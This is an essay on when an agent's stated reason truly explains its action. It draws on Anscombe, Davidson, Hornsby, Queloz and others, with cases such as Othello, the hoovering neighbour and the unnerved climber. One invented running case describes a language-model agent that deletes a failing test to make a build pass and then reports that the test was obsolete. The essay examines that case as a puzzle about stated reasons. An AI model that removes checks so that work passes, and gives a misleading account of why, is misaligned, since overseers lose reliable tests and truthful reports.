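# When Stated Reasons Explain an Agent's Actions

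## What it means to say that a reason explains an action

The philosophy of action studies what actions are and how to explain them. Much of it concerns everyday explanations in which an agent (anyone or anything that acts) gives a reason, such as "I sold the car because it kept breaking down." Courts, employers and friends rely on these explanations. But a person can cite a good reason for what they did, one they were aware of at the time, and still have acted for a different one. A stated reason, meaning whatever an agent says or writes as its reason for acting, is therefore a claim about the agent that may be false. Plato and Aristotle wrote about acting on reasons, but most of the tools for checking such claims date from the 1950s or later.

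### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" has several senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes by the question each one answers. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why the action happened, including things the agent never considered.

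A fact can play more than one of these roles. The fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity may count in favour of the tax and also motivate a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but she would not be acting on it.

Shakespeare's Othello illustrates the difference between normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, because Iago has tricked him into believing that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so Othello has no normative reason to kill her, and infidelity would hardly have been one anyway. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it is what explains the killing. His jealousy also explains the killing, but it is not his motivating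 reason, because he does not treat it as a point in favour of killing her.

A judge who establishes that a stated reason is good has answered the normative question but still has to determine whether that reason moved the agent.

### Anscombe's question and Davidson's answer

The modern discussion starts with the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien calls this approach "strikingly social" because it begins with a question that one person asks another.

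Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* lists three circumstances in which the question does not apply. In the first, the agent did not know they were doing the thing. Singh imagines a gardener spraying the lawn with what he takes to be weed killer. When a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, his only honest reply is "This is grass killer?" In the second, the movement was involuntary, like the jolt people sometimes feel as they fall asleep. In the third, the answer supplies evidence or a mere cause. Someone who says they knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled them has explained what caused the movement without giving a reason for it.

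Anscombe compares the answer "For no particular reason" to answering "None" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. In both cases the question is a proper one, and the reply answers it. Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, people can act intentionally without acting for a reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* attributes to her the view that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are the same.

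What must a positive answer contain? The American philosopher Donald Davidson dealt with this in a paper of 1963, now the first essay in Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*. He called an explanation that gives the agent's reason a "rationalization", with none of the word's everyday suggestion of a flattering story told afterwards. Behind every rationalization stands what Davidson called a primary reason, which has two parts:

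- a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind, which may be a desire, a moral view, a sense of duty or a passing whim;
- a belief that the action in question is of that kind.

When I flip a switch because I want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it, that desire and belief together form what Davidson calls my primary reason. The desire is a pro-attitude, which need not involve approval. In Davidson's example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. The pro-attitude and belief still show what the agent saw in the action, and to that extent make sense of it. Davidson also held that the primary reason causes the action, which Anscombe denied.

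### What a motivating reason is

Davidson's pair consists of two states of mind, and for decades most philosophers took motivating reasons to be states of mind. On this view, Othello's reason is his believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful. Jonathan Dancy objected that this would make it impossible to act for a good reason, because good reasons are facts and states of mind are not. A simpler objection is that agents seldom reason about their own minds. Othello deliberates about Desdemona's conduct, not about his own beliefs.

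Perhaps, then, motivating reasons are facts. This view fits a person who takes an umbrella because it is raining, but it implies that Othello had no motivating reason, since Desdemona was never unfaithful. Defenders reply that he acted on a merely apparent reason, something he mistook for a reason. Others hold that motivating reasons are propositions, the contents of beliefs, which may be true or false. On this view Othello did act for a reason, but the view fits poorly with ordinary English, in which "his reason was that she had been unfaithful, but she hadn't been" sounds like a contradiction.

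Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, supports the proposition view with an example. Rodrigo believes that his aunt will be ready to be picked up at about 5:30 because her flight is due at 5. A few seconds later the flight is delayed, and he does not notice. If his reason had to be a fact, he would have lost it when the flight was delayed, although nothing in his mind had changed. That is hard to accept, so the case is a good argument for treating a reason as something the agent takes to be true.

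Someone judging a case can leave the dispute open if they distinguish two explanations. "He killed her because she was unfaithful" explains the killing by a supposed fact about Desdemona, so it is false if she was innocent. "He killed her because he believed she was unfaithful" explains it by Othello's belief and can be true even though that belief was mistaken. Othello would then be accurately reporting what moved him. Showing that a stated reason is false therefore does not show that the agent has misreported what moved them.

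It also follows that an observer can identify an agent's reason without knowing whether the agent's belief is true. *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons* (Hornsby, 2007) gives the example of Sam, who heads for Beech Street because he believes that the café where he is meeting Ann is there. An onlooker who doesn't know where the café is can still say correctly why Sam is going that way.

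Occasionally the consideration an agent acts on is the belief itself. Hornsby contrasts a woman who calls the police because she believes that someone is constantly following her with a man who goes to a doctor because he believes the same about himself. Although the two explanations have the same form, the woman's reason, as she would put it, is that someone is following her, while the man's is that he believes he is being followed, since the belief may be a symptom of paranoia.

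### Whether the agent must know the fact

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that an agent must at least believe a consideration to act on it. Hornsby and several others add that when the consideration is a fact, the agent must know it. On this view, a person can act because the ice is thin, in the sense that gives their reason, only if they know that the ice is thin. Cunningham's *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons* presents a case that supports this requirement. Edmund asks his mother whether the ice on the pond will bear a skater. She tells him that it is too thin, which is true, but she believes that it is thick and is trying to trick him. Edmund reasonably believes her and stays off the ice. The thinness of the ice had no influence on what his mother told him, so it seems wrong to say that he stayed off because the ice was thin. Hornsby's explanation is that Edmund did not know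 that it was thin.

Dustin Locke responded with a variation on the story. Aliens disguised as perfect duplicates of Edmund's mother have invaded the house, and any of them would have told him that the ice was safe. By luck he asks his real mother, who inspected the pond that morning and tells him that the ice is thin. Many philosophers would deny that Edmund knows this, because he could so easily have asked an impostor. Yet it seems to Locke that Edmund still stays off the ice because it is thin. Locke therefore proposes a weaker condition than Hornsby's, that the fact must help to explain why the agent believes it. This condition gives the result he wants in both stories, while Hornsby's gives it only in the first.

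Cunningham defends the knowledge condition by questioning the verdict on the alien case. A fact can cause someone to act, and they can regard that fact as a good reason to act that way, without their acting in response to that reason. A climber may refuse a cliff out of sheer nerves while also thinking that nerves are a good reason to refuse. So, Cunningham argues, it is not obvious that Edmund responds to the thinness of the ice as a reason.

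Reasonable people have different intuitions about the alien case, so it is too weak a basis for choosing between the two conditions. But both conditions rule out the failed trick, which is the kind of case a judge is more likely to meet. If an agent's belief is true only by coincidence, the safe explanation cites the belief and not the fact. To tell whether the belief is true by coincidence, the judge has to ask how the agent came to hold it.

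### Four ways a stated reason can fail

A stated reason can be a lie. In another of Singh's examples, Jordy knows that volunteering at a charity would help others and regards that as a point in its favour, but he volunteers only to impress a romantic interest. If he tells the charity that he came to help others, knowing that this is not why he came, he is lying, even though volunteering there does help others.

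Suppose instead that Jordy sincerely believes his account. Then it is a confabulation, a false account of one's own reasons that the speaker does not know is made up. He could say and do exactly what he would if he were lying, so a test of honesty would not expose him as a confabulator. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* mentions experiments in which people choosing among identical items tended to take the one on the right, and then said they chose it for its superior quality.

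A stated reason may also be true but incomplete, as most are, and this is usually harmless. A sailor who says she is easing one sail because it will stop another from backing has given the belief in Davidson's pair but not the desire, and nobody needs to be told that she wants to stop it. The incompleteness matters when the agent leaves out another consideration that moved them, particularly one they would rather not mention.

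The last failure is easier to overlook. The stated reason may be the reason for a different action. A reason explains an action under some descriptions and not others. *Intention*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. "I wanted the light on" explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although the two were one event. Institutional versions of this failure are less innocent. A company that has to say why it dismissed a particular employee may give its true reasons for shrinking the department, which don't explain why it chose that employee.

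### Reasons stated before, during and after

The timing of an agent's statement also affects what it can show. Anscombe opened her book with three uses of the idea of intention: stating an intention for the future, acting intentionally, and having a further intention in acting. Davidson at first expected intentions for the future to be easy to explain in terms of the other two, but later found them the hardest of the three to explain.

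A reason someone gives before acting is a reason for what they intend to do, which differs from evidence that they will do it. Someone who says they will go for a run because they need the exercise is giving a reason to run. If they say instead that they always run on Tuesdays, they may only be offering evidence that the run will happen. Anscombe noted that such an announcement can turn out false because the speaker was lying, or because they meant it and did not carry it out. An honest reason given in advance can therefore fail to explain anything, because the person never acts or later acts for a different reason.

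While an agent is acting, their stated reason has to fit what they think the action will achieve. Anscombe's condition is that a person who claims to be doing something to bring about a result cannot also accept that the action will not bring it about. If they accept this and carry on, they had some other intention.

An agent who states a reason after acting knows how the action turned out and perhaps who is unhappy about it. The agent therefore has both the information and a motive to construct a justification. The stated reason may still be accurate, but its fit with the outcome is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the agent already knew the outcome when giving the reason.

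### Two cases and five checks

The first of two running cases adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone hoovers the house early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They see both considerations as points in favour of hoovering then, but when asked why they did it, they mention only the lack of time. Their answer is incomplete if both considerations moved them, correct if only the lack of time did, and a lie or a confabulation if only the prospect of annoying the neighbour did. Their behaviour would look the same to an observer in all three cases.

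The second case is invented and concerns a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps. A programmer tells the agent to make a build pass. The build automatically assembles the program and runs its tests, and it passes only if every test does. One test keeps failing. The agent deletes that test, the build passes, and the agent writes that the test covered a feature the software no longer supports.

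If the software has dropped the feature, that is a normative reason for deleting the test. That may not have been the agent's reason, because deleting the test was also a quick way to make the build pass. The case also does not specify whether the agent checked any record of which features remain. If it did not, and the sentence is true by luck, then on both Hornsby's condition and Locke's, the feature's removal was not why the agent deleted the test. Whether a program can have motivating reasons at all is an open question, so "the agent's reason" is a provisional phrase.

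Someone judging either case can make five checks, in this order:

1. whether the agent acted because of the stated reason, or merely had that reason and acted;
2. whether the reason led to the action in the right way;
3. whether the reason fits the order of the agent's plan, in which some steps are for the sake of others;
4. what the agent does when the plan may fail;
5. whether the speaker was in a position to know the answer.

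## Checking that the agent acted because of the reason

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson's 1963 paper arguing that reasons are causes, centres on the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Davidson imagines a man who exercised, wanted to lose weight and thought that exercise would help. All of this could be true even if the man exercised only because a friend had talked him into it. Davidson asks what else must be true for the man to have exercised because he wanted to lose weight.

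### Davidson's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. To explain an action by the agent's reason, we have to cite a pro-attitude and a belief that show what the agent saw in the action.
2. An agent often has several such pairs, each of which makes the same action look reasonable from the agent's point of view.
3. The agent may have acted on only one of them, so a pair can make the action look reasonable without explaining it.
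4. Something further must therefore connect the explaining pair to the action.
5. Causation would do this, and nobody has offered a satisfactory alternative.

Davidson concluded that the agent's reason is the pair of a desire and a belief that caused the action, a view philosophers call causalism. In one of his examples, a poisoner wants to save Charles pain and also wants Charles out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive and be wrong about which one made him act.

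The fifth step is the most questionable. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, reads it as an inference to the best explanation, so it holds only until someone finds an equally good way to distinguish the reason an agent acted on from the reasons the agent merely had. Philosophers call the task of finding one "Davidson's challenge".

Davidson ends up with two necessary conditions: the agent has such a pair for the action under the description we are explaining, and the pair causes the action. A stated reason that fails either condition is not the explanation. The conditions are not sufficient, as Speaks (2004) emphasises in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* and Davidson himself says in a footnote. A reason can meet both and still produce the action by a freakish route (a deviant causal chain), so judges need to check the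 route separately.

The causal condition is not enough on its own. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, shows this with the example of someone who walks to the library to borrow a book and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid ice. There is only one walk, and both desires helped to cause it. If causing the walk were enough, the desire to avoid ice would be a reason for going to the library. We also have to ask which desire makes sense of going to the library and which makes sense of keeping to the sunny side.

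One objection to Davidson's view that reasons are causes was that desires and beliefs are states, while causes are events. Davidson answered that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Some event must also have triggered the action, but it is often easy to find. A driver who signals a turn may have wanted to arrive safely for the whole journey, but he raises his arm at that moment because he notices the turn coming up. A judge can therefore quickly rule out any stated reason that the agent learned of only after acting, since it did not cause the action.

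The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré raised the other objection. They argued that causal claims imply generalizations, whereas "she did it because he threatened her" does not imply that she would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson agreed that no precise laws connect reasons with actions, but he replied that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. He thought that some law must cover each case, perhaps one in the terms of physics or neurology, but that nobody has to know it. So if an agent had the same reason last week and did nothing, that is some evidence against the stated reason but does not refute it.

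### The view that Davidson attacked

Before 1963, many philosophers believed that reasons could not be causes. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *Reasons, actions, and the will*, illustrate this view with the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude." These philosophers would have accepted the sentence but denied that it names the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Several of them wrote for a series of short monographs that Davidson later called "small red books". Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, complains that Davidson dismissed these writers all together although they disagreed about much. They shared a suspicion of any attempt to explain human conduct on the model of the natural sciences.

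Their positive proposal drew heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. They said that when we learn someone's reason, we learn what kind of action it is. If we discover that a man handing over money is repaying a debt, we understand his action because we can place it in a pattern of beliefs, practices and expectations. Davidson accepted this but denied that it competes with a causal explanation, because we often redescribe events by their causes. For example, when we call an injury a burn, we redescribe it and also state what caused it.

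He illustrated the point with an example from A. I. Melden, one of the red-book authors. A driver approaching a turn knows that he should signal by raising his arm, and he raises it. Melden suggested that in this context the driver has signalled. But the context shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, and he might have raised it to wave to a friend.

Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, explains the disagreement by separating two questions. When we ask why Erin left a meeting, we may want to know what could be said for leaving from her point of view, or why she did in fact leave. The first question may have many good answers, including some that played no part in her leaving. Davidson insisted on an answer to the second. Hieronymi agrees that we need one, but she does not think it follows that the answer must be causal.

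### Answers that do without causes

In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru gives a simple case for comparing the replies. Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol. What makes meeting Carol her reason for going?

Carl Ginet answers that the link between reason and action is an intention that accompanies the action. Amelie intends, by travelling, to meet Carol, and this is enough whether or not the intention caused the trip. Ginet defends this view only for free actions. A judge who follows him will try to find out what the agent was aiming at while acting. This is good advice, but Amelie may also intend to see Steve while she is in town, without travelling in order to see him. And in a contested case, anyone who doubts that Carol was the reason will also doubt that Amelie intended, by travelling, to meet her.

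George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to purpose. Amelie travelled in order to meet Carol, and they hold that "in order to" describes a basic feature of action that we cannot analyse in causal terms. Sehon grants that every purposeful act has a causal story but argues that these stories have nothing in common that physical science could identify. Capraru replies that sciences other than physics could find what they have in common. Physics will probably never give a general description of natural selection either, yet biologists do not conclude that adaptation has no causal explanation. I think this is a good reply, although it does not show that anyone will succeed in reducing purposes to causes. On this teleological view, the judge should ask what the trip was for, which is the right question, but the view provides no method of answering it.

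Hieronymi's own account is deliberately minimal. An agent who acts for reasons takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, and in doing so forms an intention, which she then carries out. This whole complicated fact explains Erin's departure, and her reason is the part of it that settled the question for her. The account allows for mistakes, since Erin can settle the question on the ground that the meeting is over when it is not. It also leaves open whether the explanation is causal. Hieronymi admits that it does not analyse what settling a question involves, and that some readers will therefore think it explains nothing yet. A judge can still use it to describe what a finding should identify, which is the consideration that settled the question for the agent. A consideration that she merely noticed and approved of may not have done so.

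Kietzmann finds two more answers in older work. Anscombe held that agents normally know what they are doing and why without observing themselves, and that the reason they act on is the one included in this knowledge. G. H. von Wright also required that the reason fit the agent's character and biography. If we combine the two views, the agent's own statement has a special standing, but a judge can check it against the rest of the agent's life. Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own account of how we interpret people works in much the same way. The interpreter looks for the reason that best fits the action, the situation and the agent's background knowledge, without searching for causes.

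### Evidence from the wider pattern

The followers of Wittgenstein have the most to say about evidence. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, recounts a case Wittgenstein made up for a lecture. Wittgenstein is walking along a river with his student James Taylor when Taylor stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor says he was pointing at something. Another explanation is that he subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. We would accept Taylor's explanation if he had never shown unfriendly feelings, was known to be truthful, and had a church steeple in view to point at.

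Queloz draws up a list of the evidence that can bear on such a question:

- what the agent said or did at the time;
- what the agent said or did earlier or later, especially when someone asked for reasons;
- which reasons had weighed with the agent in comparable situations;
- what is in or out of character for the agent;
- what the agent would have said if asked;
- what the agent is able to do.

A judge can use this list without taking a position on causation. But Queloz points out that Davidson's challenge has two parts, which are to tell which reason someone acted on and to say what makes it true that they acted on it. The Wittgensteinian reply to both is that the agent's reason is the one that weighed most in their deliberation, or the one that makes best sense of the pattern of what they say and do. Agents need not have gone over the reason in their heads, because what they treat as a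 reason in practice also counts.

D'Oro (2019) defends a view of this kind in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, with an example about Maria, who cycles to work. Cycling would help Maria lose weight and is better for the environment than driving. If she belongs to the Green Party, recycles religiously and switches off all her appliances at night, we can reasonably infer that she cycles for the environment. D'Oro says that learning that Maria's reason is whichever one caused her to cycle would not help us choose between these reasons, because we would still have to find out which one that was.

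But suppose that Maria also wants to lose weight, and that the two reasons fit what we know about her equally well. D'Oro accepts that her method then can't settle which reason Maria acted on, and that there may be no determinate answer. The causalist in her dialogue objects with a story about Admiral Nelson, who went on deck in full uniform at Trafalgar and was shot. Historians disagree about whether he wanted glory, dreaded a scandal at home or was merely reckless. Suppose that in fact he had briefly lost his memory and thought he was going for a stroll in the park. Nobody could ever discover this, but it would still be why he went on deck. With a fictional character, there are no further facts beyond what the author has written.

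D'Oro replies that psychological processes are real but irrelevant, because explaining an action means showing that it was rational given certain aims and beliefs. I find this hard to accept. When a court asks whether a man poisoned Charles out of pity or convenience, it is asking what actually motivated him, and the most persuasive account might be wrong. But D'Oro is right that causalism does not tell anyone how to find the cause.

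### How causalists respond

Capraru concedes more to non-causalists than most causalists do. Capraru thinks Ginet in particular has met Davidson's challenge, so causalism needs a better argument. Capraru's new argument starts from the fact that people often do what they have reason to do. They would often act differently if they had different reasons, and we can predict their actions from their reasons much better than by chance. This is easy to understand if reasons tend to cause the actions they support, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence.

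A non-causalist could say that the correlation has no further explanation, but then it remains a coincidence. They could also suppose that reasons and actions have a common cause, but nobody has identified one. Or they could say that intentions cause actions, and that agents form their intentions "in light of" their reasons. Capraru asks what this metaphor means. If it means that the reasons cause the intentions, then reasons still cause actions, though indirectly.

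This argument strongly supports the claim that reasons cause actions. It gives weaker support to Davidson's further claim that something is the agent's reason because it causes the action. Someone could accept that the agent's reason always causes the action but hold that the accompanying intention makes it the agent's reason. Capraru answers that they would then have to explain why the intention and the causal connection always occur together. That demand is reasonable, but it only shifts the burden of proof.

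Capraru makes two further criticisms of the view that an agent's reason is whichever one makes most sense of the action. First, the view makes people look more rational than they are. We often procrastinate or drink too much for short-sighted reasons while having much better reasons not to. Second, it threatens to make motives depend on who is judging. Observers with different information might find different reasons most illuminating, and it would be unjust to convict someone on the basis of a motive that exists only relative to one observer.

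Queloz looks for a compromise in which reasons are not causes, but explanations that cite them are causal in a broad sense. These explanations pick out features of a person that are associated with the events that caused the action. A judge can adopt something like this view without waiting for philosophers to agree. The judge has to establish that the reason made a difference to what the agent did. The agent's words, habits and character are evidence of this, but they can be misleading.

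### Because of one reason and not another

Stated reasons often include a denial. An agent who says "I did it because I had no time later, not to annoy the neighbour" claims that one reason led to the action and another did not, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

Jason Dickenson, whose argument Hieronymi summarises, holds that explanations of this sort are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. He argues that Davidson cannot explain why an agent acted for only one of two reasons that she recognised. Saying that Amelie's wish to see Carol caused her trip does little to explain why she acted on that wish rather than on her wish to see Steve. Davidson could reply that he was trying to say what it is for an agent to act on a particular reason, not why that reason prevailed. But a judge who wants to know why it prevailed could not learn this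 from his account.

A more radical doubt is whether anyone aware of two reasons ever acts on just one of them. People ordinarily assume that this happens, and those who say "because of this, not because of that" may be sincere. But they are reporting their conscious reasoning, which does not make them authorities on the mechanism that moved them. If someone sees two points in favour of an action, it is not obvious what would stop one of them from contributing. Davidson himself remarks that what people later call "the reason" was often, when they acted, one consideration among many. D'Oro likewise allows that she might have gone to a conference in Dublin both for its theme and for the city, in which case there is no answer to which of the two was her reason.

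I don't think this makes all such claims meaningless, but the judge should first ask what the speaker is contrasting the action with. Suppose the person who hoovers early in the morning also has some dusting to do before they leave. Lack of time is a good explanation of why they hoovered that morning rather than in the evening. It doesn't explain why they hoovered at seven and dusted at eight rather than the other way round, so if they chose that order to wake the neighbour, they were also acting to annoy the neighbour. "Because I had no time, not to annoy the neighbour" may therefore be a true answer to why they hoovered that morning but a false answer to why they hoovered before dusting.

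The same approach applies to Asarnow's example of a walk to the library. The book explains why the person went there rather than staying at home, and the ice explains why they took the sunny side rather than the shady one. Wording can matter in a similar way in explanations that don't involve reasons. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, "Jack's walking in the room" and "Jack's stomping in the room" may describe the same event, which woke Jill up, but only the second description helps explain why she woke.

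### Asking what would have happened without the reason

Once the contrast is clear, a judge can proceed as follows:

1. List the rival reasons, including any that the agent would prefer not to mention.
2. Cross out those the agent was not aware of before acting.
3. For each that remains, ask what the agent would have done without it, with everything else as similar as possible.
4. If the agent would have acted in the same way without any one of them, look for evidence of how the action actually came about.

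People on both sides of the debate can use the third step. D'Oro, who rejects causalism, asks whether she would have accepted the invitation if the conference had been in Sheffield, in Reading or at a hotel next to Milan's Malpensa airport. She also concludes that her nine-year-old comes to the supermarket for a promised magazine, since the child would not have come without it.

The judge has to imagine the agent without the reason, and changing the facts may not be enough to remove it. If there had been time to hoover later but the person had not known it, they would still have had the same reason. The change should also be as small as possible. Imagining that the neighbour is away removes the prospect of annoying him, but also any fear that he will complain.

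Even a careful use of the test can give the wrong answer. Megan Fritts, whom Capraru discusses, holds that explanations by reasons depend on what would have happened otherwise, and she considers a case that challenges this view. She goes to an egg stand because she has a crush on the person who runs it, although she believes she is going because she wants to make omelettes. If she had known that her crush would not be there, she would still have gone, for the omelettes. The test therefore seems to rule out the crush as her reason, even though it was her actual reason. Fritts replies that the omelettes were not motivating her and that something else would have had to change before they did, so in the situation most like the actual one, except that she knows her crush is away, she would stay at home.

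Capraru answers with a case in which nothing further has to change. A shopper goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados. He is also running out of Greek yogurt, but he doesn't think of this. If there had been no discount, he would have consulted a checklist, as he always does when unsure whether to go. The yogurt is on the list, so he would have gone anyway, even though the avocados were his only reason for the trip he actually made.

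The table applies the test to the hoovering. Each row covers a different possibility for what actually moved the person. The last column gives the result a judge would reach if they counted something as a reason only if the person would not have hoovered early without it.

| What moved the person | Without the lack of time | Without the prospect of annoyance | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
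| Lack of time only | Does not hoover early | Hoovers early | Lack of time (correct) |
| Annoyance only | Hoovers early | Does not hoover early | Annoyance (correct) |
| Both, with neither enough alone | Does not hoover early | Does not hoover early | Both (correct) |
| Both, with either enough alone | Hoovers early | Hoovers early | Neither (wrong) |
| Annoyance only, with lack of time as a backup | Hoovers early | Hoovers early | Neither (wrong) |

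The backup case deserves the most attention because it is probably more common than the case of annoyance alone. Someone who wants a clean house and has no time later would usually hoover early even if the neighbour were deaf. They can then truthfully say, "I would have done it anyway." This shows that lack of time would have been enough to make them hoover, but not that it actually made them do it.

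If the person would still have hoovered early with either one of the reasons removed, the judge can next imagine removing both. If they would then have waited, at least one of the reasons mattered, but the judge still does not know which. The judge now has to look at what actually happened, such as whether the person checked the day's schedule before getting the hoover out, whether they started with the wall they share with the neighbour, and whether they hoovered at the same hour on other busy days when the neighbour was away. As in the yogurt case, the judge can also ask whether the person had the supposed reason in mind at all. None of this evidence is conclusive, and if it does not settle the question, the judge should say only that the person had both reasons and that nothing shows they acted on lack of time alone.

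The test can also pick out conditions that were not the agent's reasons. The person would not have hoovered during a power cut, but the electricity was not their reason for hoovering. Davidson's requirement of a matching pro-attitude and belief helps exclude such conditions by limiting reasons to things the agent saw in the action.

The language-model agent says it deleted the failing test because the software no longer supports the feature. A rival explanation is that it deleted the test because doing so would make the build pass. The first thing to check is the order of events. If the agent had seen nothing about the feature before deleting the test, and looked for a record of it only when writing its report, the stated reason is doubtful. The next thing to check is whether the reason explains why the agent deleted this test rather than others. Suppose the project contains two other tests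 of the same abandoned feature, both of which still pass, and the agent left them alone. The failure explains that difference, but the end of support does not. The end of support might still explain why the agent deleted the test rather than repairing the code.

A programmer can restart the agent from the same point with one reason removed, which nobody can do with the person who hoovered that morning. In one version the feature is still in use, and in the other the agent isn't told to make the build pass. Because a model's behaviour can vary between runs, the programmer would have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent deletes the test. If it usually deletes the test when the feature is still in use, and usually leaves an obsolete test alone when nobody has asked for a passing build, the evidence favours the rival reason, that the agent wanted the build to pass, over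 its stated reason, that the test was obsolete.

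## Checking that the reason led to the action in the right way

A judge can establish that an agent would not have acted without the stated reason and still be wrong to accept that reason as the explanation. In Davidson's best-known example, from his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to rid himself of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens, and the other man falls.

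### Why the climber did not act for the reason

The climber meets both of Davidson's conditions. His desire and belief make sense of letting go, and they caused his hands to loosen. Imagining him without the desire doesn't rule it out as his reason either, since he would have stayed calm and held on. But he never chose to let go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* compares his movement to a muscle twitch or the effect of a strong gust of wind, which happen to a person rather than being things the person does. If he later says "I let go because he was dragging me off the mountain", he cites a desire that he had and that led to the fall. His explanation is still wrong, because it presents an accident as a killing he chose to commit.

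According to Schlosser's *Bending it Like Beckham*, the reason in such cases causes an intermediate state, such as nervousness, which then causes the movement. The same movement would have been an ordinary action if nervousness had not produced it. Philosophers call this basic deviance because the causal chain goes wrong before the agent has done anything.

A causal chain can also deviate after the agent has acted. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses an unpractised gunman whose shot misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, and his wish to kill explains why he fired, but it doesn't make the trampling something he did intentionally. The climber, by contrast, did nothing intentionally under any description, so his wish to be rid of the weight doesn't explain any action of his.

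Keil points out that the climber could lose his grip by accident even if he had an intention to let go, which is a firmer state of mind than a desire and a belief. He might decide to let go right now, be unnerved by the decision, and lose control of his hands before he can carry it out.

### Taking something as a reason

Perhaps the climber never treated the danger as a reason for letting go. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, gives five conditions for taking a consideration as a reason when working out what to do:

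1. the agent takes the consideration to be true;
2. this disposes the agent to perform the action;
3. the agent is aware of being so disposed;
4. the agent is disposed to offer the consideration as a justification when discussing the action;
5. the disposition to offer it causes the disposition to act, and does so in a non-deviant way.

To act for the reason, the agent must also form an intention because of it, and that intention must cause and guide the action. An agent can act for a reason out of habit, without reasoning at the time, if its disposition to offer the justification helps to explain the action.

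Whether this excludes the climber depends on the details of the story. Schlosser describes George, who sometimes has racist thoughts while deciding what to do and dismisses them because they conflict with his values. A climber who is horrified by the thought of dropping his partner resembles George. He would never offer the danger as a justification, so he does not take it as a reason. But another climber might think the danger a good justification, decide to let go, and only then lose his nerve. This climber can meet all five conditions. The further requirement that his intention cause the movement non-deviantly does exclude him, but non-deviant causation is the notion we were trying to explain. In other papers, Schlosser explains it by requiring each link in a non-deviant chain to be the exercise of a disposition that makes the next step rational.

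In *Mental Causation*, Brewer (1995) says that the climber's reason supports letting go, but that this support has nothing to do with why her hands loosen. He compares her to a person who knows that there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that this person's next belief, whatever it is, will make her believe that the room contains twelve children. She then sees seven girls and forms that belief. It is true, and what she saw supports it, but she doesn't understand why she is right.

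For Brewer, someone who acts for a reason must have some grasp of why the action is right, and this grasp must help to produce the action. The grasp can't be a matter of consulting a general rule, because the agent would then need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. Brewer admits that the name for this dependence, "causation in virtue of rationalization", is only a placeholder. Still, the hypnotist example suggests a way to detect when the dependence is missing, since the woman would have concluded that there were twelve children even if she had seen three girls.

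### Following the content of the reason

Several philosophers have turned this idea into a condition on action. They require an agent's movement to be sensitive to the content of the reason or intention behind it, so that if the content had been different, the movement would have differed correspondingly. Schlosser similarly holds that a reason must cause the action in virtue of its content.

This gives the right result for the climber. If nerves loosened his grip, both hands would have slipped at once even if he had decided to let go with only his left hand or to count to three first. A climber who lets go on purpose can let go with one hand or wait. He can also correct himself, for example by shaking the rope free if it catches on his glove.

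John Searle required the intention to remain effective throughout the action, but Keil objects that a gunman can do nothing about a bullet once he has fired it. A reasonable version of the condition would therefore require this sensitivity only while the agent can still influence what happens.

Christopher Peacocke described a harder case, in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain and then stimulates the patient's nerves to produce exactly the intended movement. If the patient had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one instead. The movement is perfectly sensitive to the intention, yet Peacocke thinks the patient has not acted, because agents must originate their own actions. He proposed excluding any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions.

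John Bishop showed that this excludes too much. If an assistant merely holds together two wires that connect the patient's nerves, the patient still seems to be the one who moves. Bishop instead requires that any feedback, the information an agent uses to adjust a movement, return to the agent's own brain. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that the neurophysiologist could simply pass the feedback on to the patient. The paper also describes a hypothetical agent who steers by mirrors and fake images, and whose body moves as intended only by accident. Sensitivity to content is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a reason guided an action.

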